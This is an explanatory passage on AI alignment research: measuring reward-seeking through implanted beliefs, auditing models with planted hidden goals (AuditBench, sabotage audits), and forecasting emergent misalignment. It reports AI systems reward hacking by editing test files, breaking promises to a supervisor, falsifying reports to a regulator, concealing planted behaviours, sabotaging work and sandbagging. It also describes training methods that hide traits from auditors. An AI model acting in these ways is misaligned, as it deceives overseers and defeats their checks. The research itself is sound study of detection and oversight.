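| Hypothesis | One belief: the grader rewards comprehensions | Copy A: grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops | Copy B: grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seeks the grader's approval | More comprehensions | More comprehensions | More loops |
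| The model serves the user, and assumes the user agrees with the grader unless it learns otherwise | More comprehensions | More loops | More comprehensions |
| The documents only make a style more salient | More comprehensions | Same as copy B | Same as copy A |

With one belief, all three hypotheses predict the same thing. With two copies they come apart, and the researchers measure the result as a gap:

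gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers use log-odds, the scale in Smolin and Wilder's formula, instead of raw rates, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is about ten times as large as a rise from 50% to 54%.

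The researchers trained each copy on 9,200 documents, half about each party. One document is a screencast script in which code that consistently uses comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. Another is the transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive treats double quotation marks as a matter of core values. The researchers matched the amount of text about each party and kept its structure and tone similar. They also avoided describing how AI models behave, since a model might imitate the description. They then gave both copies the same coding task, without stating in the prompt what either party wanted.

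### Coding style over the course of training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and these checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiment covered three choices of style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. It also covered four parties: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that the researchers expected to matter little. Four parties make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies.

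Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three of the grader's pairings with another party. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000, to three decimal places, for each pairing. But the change varied by test. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and the user probably moved in the user's favor (the probability of an increase was 0.171), and on a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probabilities of an increase ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

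Gaps between the other parties, such as users against leadership, changed much less. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the work, argues that if fine-tuning had simply made the later checkpoints more willing to follow any authority in the documents, the gap would have risen for every pair. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model that follows users and leadership equally has a gap of zero between them, however closely it follows both. If a later checkpoint took all its documents more seriously, a small existing preference for the grader would grow, while gaps near zero would stay near zero.

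When the researchers asked the four checkpoints about the grader's preferences, all of them answered almost perfectly, so the later ones had not learned the documents better. But the later ones mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning while coding. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the answers in which the model had correctly recalled a party's preference. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. This evidence is only decent, because the filter discarded so much data. On each of ten tests, it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

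The later checkpoints may therefore give more weight to the grader, consider it more often, or both. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, so either change would count as an increase.

### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers ran a second experiment on honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The model then faced a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model made the promise and then broke it.

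| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that did what the leadership wanted would have broken its promise more often in the second condition than in the first. Both checkpoints broke it more often in the first, the late one by a wide margin. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule that a broken commitment was a failure whether or not the task got done. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, made the promise, and used the tool. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

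The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so these figures don't show that a false belief made the model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behavior very little. Nearly all the change came in the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty, which kept its promise 91% of the time. One could read this optimistically, since a belief about the grader made a model that usually broke its word keep it, but the good behavior would presumably last only as long as the belief.

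The early checkpoint's rates fell well below their starting point in both conditions. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more salient, regardless of which party was supposed to want them. So the assumption that the documents did not affect salience was false, at least for this checkpoint. The design partly allows for this, because both copies read about honesty and a general push toward it should lower both rates. But the push may differ in strength between copies or checkpoints, so the individual percentages are poor estimates of how either checkpoint would behave without the documents. The late checkpoint's 78-point difference is much harder to attribute to a general push toward honesty, which would have lowered the 87% as well.

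Two further limitations call for caution. The documents described situations similar to the test, in which some constraint blocked a task, so the model did not have to apply its new belief to a very different situation. The honesty experiment also compared the grader only with the leadership. Without a comparison that excluded the grader, such as one between users and leadership, it can't show that the late checkpoint's sensitivity was specific to the grader. The coding-style experiment did show this to some degree.

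### A check on models that cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two such models independently by rewarding them for passing tests on coding tasks. Both learned to edit the test files, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Højmark and colleagues used the same documents and settings as before.

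| Model | Average gap in the grader's favor, original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models were not just repeating a trick from them. The difference between the two models also matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted the cheating more thoroughly.

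This was a risky prediction, and it succeeded. But it was not a test with a known answer, because a model can reward-hack out of habit. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests may not know that a grader exists. Nobody had independently established that Redwood's models were thinking about graders, although gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had suggested it. The original gpt-oss-120b's 33 points are also notable because nobody had trained that model to cheat.

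### What else the documents may have changed

Fine-tuning produces a new model, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about the original. To do so, they have to assume that the training documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. This assumption may not hold, because documents can change a behavior without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's tendency to reward-hack could make it reward-hack more or less often, even though they contained no examples of reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues wrote their documents about what graders and leaders want instead of what models do, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

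Some of their own data show that fine-tuning changed more than beliefs. They had trained three models to please a known party, and before fine-tuning on the documents, these models sided with that party in 67% to 72% of conflicts in a separate test. Afterward, the rates dropped to between 37% and 46%. Each model still favored its own party about three times as often as either rival, so the measurement could still detect the preference, but the procedure had weakened it. If this happens in other models, their true preferences may be stronger than the gaps suggest. If it happens more in some models than in others, comparisons between them are less reliable.

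The researchers concede that they did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would have been the most direct check. They did look into several narrower possibilities:

- **Luck in the choice of documents.** They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with different samples of documents, and the final rates stayed within 4 points of one another. The samples overlapped heavily, so fully independent ones would probably vary more.
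- **Believability.** A model that had been through a lot of grading might find it more plausible that graders care about quotation marks than that executives do. Asked to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint gave scores 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the early one, with no clear penalty for any one party. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's explicit ratings may not reflect what it absorbs in training.
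- **Longer reasoning.** Later checkpoints might have had more chances to remember the documents because they reasoned for longer. But the grader's advantage was also larger at the late checkpoint among answers of similar length.

Every checkpoint was given the same documents, so any remaining bias in them, such as the documents about the grader being more persuasive than the others, would affect the size of a gap more than its growth. The comparison between early and late checkpoints is therefore more reliable than the gap at any single checkpoint.

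### When the model suspects a test

The researchers also tried the easier method of stating the conflict in the prompt, but gave it up because the results were inconsistent. The method recovered loyalties that they had assigned in the prompt. It also showed both o3 checkpoints leaning toward the grader, but the lean did not consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the result depended on trivial details. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden bug, it leaned slightly against the grader in both. One GPT-5.5 answer raised the possibility that the prompt was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

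The two methods gave different results on the same checkpoints, and the researchers blamed the prompts, partly because they already expected reward-seeking to grow with training and the prompt results didn't show that growth. This reason is somewhat circular, and they acknowledge that their data on the models' reasoning would look much the same if reward-seeking had not grown. Their independent reasons are better. The prompt results changed with the placement of the text, and the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions of any kind, which would shrink its gaps regardless of how much it sought reward.

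Implanted beliefs avoid the obvious cue, but a model might still notice that they are fake. Højmark and colleagues used language models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and read the strongest cases themselves. They found only one answer in which a model, one of the reward hackers, considered whether the information about the grader might be a "red herring". The scan could detect only doubts that a model put into words, and it left out the ten tests added later for o3.

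A model can suspect that it is being tested without noticing that a belief it was given is fake. One o3 checkpoint, while following the grader's supposed taste for comprehensions, speculated that the environment "might purposely test what agent prioritizes". This suspicion doesn't spoil the measurement as disbelief would, because a reward-seeker has to think it is being graded before it can aim for a good grade. But it does limit what developers can learn from the measurement about deployment, where a model may think that nobody is grading it.

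The method may also not work for long. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers expects that fake documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and thinks even current models could learn to spot implanted facts if trained to.

### What the gap measures

The late checkpoint's results are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model simply did what it thought OpenAI's leadership wanted. They support a narrower claim than "this model wants reward". The gap is a matter of degree, and it applies to the tasks that produced it, which were mostly short programming tasks. It also depends on which parties are compared, so a model that follows the grader over users and executives might follow something else over the grader. The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from one run of one model.

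This method can support the hypothesis that a model is reward-seeking more easily than it can refute it, because a large gap is more informative than a small one. If a new model showed no gap, a developer couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use an implanted belief in a complex task even though they could state it in a quiz.

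The gap also doesn't show why a model seeks approval. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since both imply the same behavior while a grader is watching. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking, and that their risks differ.

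The same kind of experiment might separate some of these hypotheses. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader's scores will change its weights, and another that nobody will ever use the scores. If the model pursues high scores for their own sake, both copies should pursue them, but if it does so only to avoid retraining, the second copy should stop. If the second copy continued, a defender of the retraining hypothesis could reply that it never believed the scores would go unused.

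## Checking the methods on models with planted goals

When Højmark and colleagues checked their measure of reward-seeking on models that had learned to cheat, they had no known correct answer to compare the result with. Other methods for finding goals have the same problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies using model organisms on the grounds that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. If researchers plant a goal themselves, they can count how often a method finds it.

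Whoever uses the method also must not know what was planted. An investigator who knows that a model secretly favors Russia can find signs of this in almost any conversation about foreign policy, much as Adler could fit any case to his theory. In a blind audit, the investigators don't know what the model's makers planted, so they have to think of the right hypothesis as well as find evidence for it. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, so that the audit can also measure how often the method leads to a false alarm.

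### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and others ran the first well-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One technique they used was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret.

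Finding the objective was harder than finding the behaviors associated with it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a replica of the same model. They had used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own behavior. With the add-on, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviors associated with its objective, compared with 2 without it. But it never identified the objective itself, which was to score well with a reward model. Someone who saw only the 16 reported behaviors could reasonably conclude that they were unrelated.

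Investigators did worse in a later game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of the ten detection methods reliably identified those models.

Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

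### AuditBench

The largest such test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviors. The researchers planted every behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They used synthetic document fine-tuning for the others, with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behavior. They then trained every model not to disclose its behavior when questioned, using either a milder or a stricter version of this training.

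Some of the behaviors are broad, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another is skeptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. Most of the behaviors are habits rather than goals. A few descriptions mention a goal, such as getting users to become attached to the model, but the benchmark mainly tests whether an investigator can find a pattern of behavior. As the replica showed, that can be easier than finding the goal behind it.

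The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The researchers tell it that PRISM-4 has a planted behavior, let it chat with the model, and usually give it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, which is given the true behavior, counts the run as a success if any guess captures the core of that behavior. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, so every overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

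### Ten guesses

A list of ten guesses is wrong only if all ten are wrong, so it rules out much less than a single guess would. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs. If it made ten guesses in every run and at most one was right, about 94% of its guesses were wrong.

Some successes may also be lucky guesses. The 14 behaviors include flattery, deference to mistaken users and self-promotion, which are common complaints about AI assistants. Suppose an investigator submitted the same ten complaints every time, without looking at the model, and five of them were on the benchmark's list. It would succeed with 5 of the 14 behaviors, or 36%, about what the real agent achieved with ordinary chat.

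Luck can't explain the more unusual discoveries, though, because hardly anyone would guess without evidence that a model is too kind to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behavior with chat alone, but with one prompting tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Finding a behavior this unusual is good evidence that a method works, much better than finding flattery. A useful control would be to run the same agent on an unmodified Llama and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviors.

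An investigator who knows that a model has a planted goal also never has to judge whether the model is benign. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could make that judgment. A human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts per set of audits, which covered five versions of Claude. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Coin flips would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so this is decent evidence despite the small number of models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their goals, and some stated their intentions outright.

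### Which tools helped

The table gives AuditBench's success rates over all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Three prompting tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with another model writing many prompts at once | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
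| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text, such as a letter that begins "Dear", instead of answering a user. A helper model wrote up to 100 openings at a time for the model to continue.

Tools that use activations did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (a way to translate activations from a middle layer into words), and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). On document-trained models with the milder training against disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

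How the researchers planted the behavior affected success rates at least as much as the tool did. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stricter training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Text completion may do so well on document-trained models because those models learned by predicting documents about PRISM-4's behavior. When asked to continue a document, such a model may produce another of the same kind. The tool would then have recovered part of the training data. That is useful to an auditor, but it is not a general way to detect goals, because a model that picked up a goal through reinforcement learning might never have read a document describing it.

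### From evidence to a hypothesis

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knew the true behavior decided whether a tool's output pointed toward it. Some tools that did well on such tests failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents don't use good tools enough. When text completion was available without a helper, the agent didn't try it at all in two thirds of runs. Tools can also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as in runs with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it used those questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering models toward honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

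The third explanation is that the right hypothesis is hard to think of, even with the evidence at hand. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In hindsight this seems an excellent clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

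Scientists, too, can fail to think of the right theory. Several astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it was unusual, and even he first took it for a comet. The earlier observations were evidence of a planet, but only for someone who thought to look for one. The difficulty in such cases is that nobody has yet proposed the right theory, which is a different problem from underdetermination. An agent that suspected the programming model of faking test results could have checked with a few well-chosen problems.

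In other cases the agent did have to choose between theories, and chose badly. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. The two hypotheses predict some of the same behavior, since an enthusiastic reply can look like an attempt to please. An agent could have told them apart by holding a long conversation with a user who disliked enthusiasm.

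Evidence can also get lost in summaries. In the audit of the five Claude models, the automated agent working alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always identified the sabotage, but for the other two models the sabotage didn't appear in the overall report or raise the average scores. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

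The gap depends partly on the investigator. Models much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, and they may make better use of the same evidence. The gap also depends on how well the tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new version of honesty steering that succeeded in roughly 83% to 91% of cases on document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. AuditBench's low score for honesty steering is therefore evidence against only one implementation of the idea.

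### Are planted traits easier to find?

These results are informative about real audits only if planted traits resemble the ones that models acquire by accident, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In AuditBench, each planted behavior is a separate set of adjustments that the researchers added to a finished model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, weaken a planted trait by scaling such adjustments down, which shows how separable the change can be from the rest of the model. A goal that developed throughout training would probably be more entangled with everything else the model had learned.

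Planted traits can also leave obvious traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms. They ran each one and the model it was trained from on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference often revealed the planted trait, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began with "a cozy cat coffee".

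An agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activations did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its error by representing cake all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces but sometimes also weakened the planted belief.

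Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this remedy in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) and found it unreliable. They planted three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that each version of a trait appeared about equally often in behavior. Across eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the trait harder for an activation oracle to detect in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

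Two other training methods hid the traits better. One worked the trait into the data for the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental trait would arise. The other trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the trait. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's outputs. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger models may differ. Still, if the same behavior can be easy or hard to detect depending on how the model acquired it, we can't assume that a success rate measured on one kind of organism applies to a trait with an unknown history.

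With some organisms, the bias may instead make a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. Wang and colleagues found that planting a trait can damage a model, which can make the trait harder to read. Among 19 organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

The answer key can be incomplete too. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain some models after discovering that a mistake in the data had taught them to write the user's next message as well as their own. They also didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent that correctly reported one would have been marked wrong.

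Shenoy and colleagues came close to directly testing whether results on planted traits carry over to traits a model already had. They normally train their add-on using one original model and then apply it to altered copies of that model. For two AuditBench behaviors, models described their behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when it was planted after the add-on's training, but in 8% and 10% when the original model already had it. These lower rates are still better than the 0% without the add-on, but a trait that developers didn't know about would usually be in the original model.

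### Traits that nobody planted

Researchers have now tested a few methods on traits that arose by accident. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on examples that openly show a suspected behavior, but let only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. They expect the model to learn the behavior more easily if it already has the tendency. Vafa and colleagues also used a little new training, in their inductive bias probe, to find out what a network was already disposed to learn.

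The method distinguished five organisms from their matched controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. The researchers then applied it to Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With only 5% of the weights free to change, the false claims reached 64% of the level they reached with all the weights free. Lashing out and recommending hard drugs both reached 0%.

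That matches the earlier search, but false claims about code may be easier for any model to learn than insults are. The evidence for Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, is better because the researchers also tested two other models and other behaviors for comparison. Both tests started from a behavior that somebody already suspected. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would first have to think of it, which the agent in AuditBench failed to do.

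### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and an audit with no false alarms finds nothing. If the audit detects such goals 58% of the time (the best overall rate in AuditBench), the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it detects them only 22% of the time (the average rate for the hardest group of models), the chance falls to about 8%. The detection rate for accidental goals is unknown and could be even lower.

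Repeating the same audit may not help much, because every run can miss the goal for the same reason. On one model trained on documents, the auditing agent found the model's skepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with text completion and a helper.

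## Forecasting how fine-tuning changes a model's character

Auditors look for traits a model already has. Developers would rather know in advance which traits a round of training will produce, but the best-known attempt to forecast them failed.

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

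*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey. Pre-registering a study means recording its plan in advance, so that nobody can adjust the question to fit the answer. The survey is valuable because the result is easy to explain in hindsight. One could say that someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. But if the models had stayed harmless outside programming, that would have been just as easy to explain, because the training data contained only code.

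### Measuring which rule is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues studied the problem with a dataset of bad medical advice. The rules "give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers to everything" fit such data equally well. The choice resembles the one between "get the coin" and "go right", and one might expect training to favor whichever rule is simpler for the network. They tried to measure this directly by training a model on each rule and comparing the two.

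The broad rule was easy to obtain. In an early version of the experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time. The narrow rule was much harder to obtain. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't prevent broad misalignment, even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Cutting that share to about a twelfth prevented broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

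The researchers eventually obtained the narrow rule by adding a penalty to the training score when the fine-tuned model answered non-medical questions differently from the original model. The penalty was proportional to the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With weaker penalties, a model sometimes seemed harmless on general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

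They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** Fine-tuning adds a set of numbers, x, to the model. The norm of x (the square root of the sum of its squares) measures how big the change is. The researchers multiplied x by various factors and recorded the loss, the model's error on the training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
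- **Stability.** They replaced x with x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same norm as x, then x′ does too, so the noise changes the direction of x but not its size. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- **Persistence.** They took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned.

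The broad model's lower loss is surprising, because a model that followed the narrow rule perfectly would predict the training data just as well. One possible explanation is that following the narrow rule requires checking whether a question is medical, and the check sometimes fails. The loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a few failures can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose the broad model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases, but 0.01 in the 5% where the check fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it isn't clear why the check would fail even that often.

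Loss, norm and resistance to noise let us say without circularity that training produces the broad rule because it is easier. The explanation would be empty if "easier" just meant "what training produces", but any of these measurements could have favored the narrow rule. They don't explain why the broad rule is so easy for the network, and they were made after emergent misalignment had been discovered. To measure the broad solution for a new dataset, researchers would normally fine-tune a model on it without a penalty, which would already show them the result they wanted to forecast.

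The preference for the broad rule isn't universal either. The researchers stored the fine-tuned weights in an add-on called an adapter. When they trained repeatedly on a handful of examples, about four for their smallest type of adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one, the models stayed narrow. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. So a forecast evidently has to account for the amount of data, as Marty and colleagues' formula for simplicity bias does.

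### The persona selection model

One explanation for why so little fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned is that the model has already learned to simulate a misaligned character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters in their original training, because predicting a story or an interview requires some model of the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To forecast the effect of training a model to answer x with y, one can ask what sort of character would give that answer. The Assistant should become more like that character.

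A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each example multiplies a character's weight by the probability that the character would have produced it:

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c)

The table works through two examples of insecure code, with invented numbers.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing insecure code | Weight after two examples |
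|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Sloppy programmer | 2% | 30% | 18% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 81% |

The same calculation explains why inoculation prompting can prevent emergent misalignment. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, a careful assistant would write it too. All three characters then have about the same chance of producing the example, so the weights hardly change. Researchers have found that models trained on such prompts don't become broadly misaligned, even though the code is the same. The persona selection model also fits stranger results. For instance, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names then said that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the 19th century might have.

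Marks and colleagues explained results that other researchers had already published, and their explanation depends on which characters are on the list. Suppose we add an assistant who is careful in general but malicious when programming, with a 90% chance of writing insecure code. If this character starts with a weight of 5%, it ends up with five times the weight of the malicious programmer already on the list, and the theory predicts narrow misalignment. If it starts at 0.01%, the theory predicts broad misalignment. The persona selection model doesn't specify the starting weights. Measurements like those of Soligo and colleagues might provide them, if researchers could make these measurements before fine-tuning.

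Some of its predictions are easier to prove wrong. Developers can train a model to keep its instructions secret by having it either claim that it doesn't know what they are or say that it isn't able to share them. The first response is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Someone could train both models and compare how often they lie about other things. If the rates were the same, the prediction would be wrong.

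Marks and colleagues also accept that behavior unlike that of any person, fictional character or other persona would count against their theory. They discuss several possible cases. Some language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the equation incorrect and then correct in the same reply. Certain strings of gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to see why gibberish would persuade any character to comply.

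Their explanation is that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too, though the character is still a chemist. Each of these explanations is plausible, but a theory that can attribute any odd behavior to a faulty simulation rules out very little. By Popper's rule for auxiliary assumptions, the explanation must have testable consequences of its own. One might be that such errors become rarer as models become more capable, while errors of character do not.

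Marks and colleagues also don't claim that the theory is complete. They describe a range of views, from one in which the model only simulates characters to one in which it has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task the model liked, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it generally favored whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training typically gave each result about 50%. This counts against the view that the post-trained model is purely a predictor of text, since preferences don't affect how a coin lands. But Marks and colleagues show that each of the other views can explain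 the model's behavior, so the experiment doesn't help choose between them.

### Forecasts for 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts like these on a larger scale. They chose 24 propensities (tendencies such as sycophancy, power-seeking and caring about the user), trained three models to show each one, and measured how the other 23 changed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which had only the original training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 50 answers that displayed one propensity. They also tried instructions in the prompt, examples in the prompt, and reinforcement learning.

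A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait from 0 to 100. The researchers call the effect of training trait A on trait B spillover:

S(A → B) = z_B(after training A) − z_B(before)

Here z_B is the average log-odds of the scores, logit((score + 0.5)/101), over the test questions, divided by its typical spread. The researchers removed test questions that measured more than one trait and left out 24 of the 240 main training and prompting runs because the target trait barely changed.

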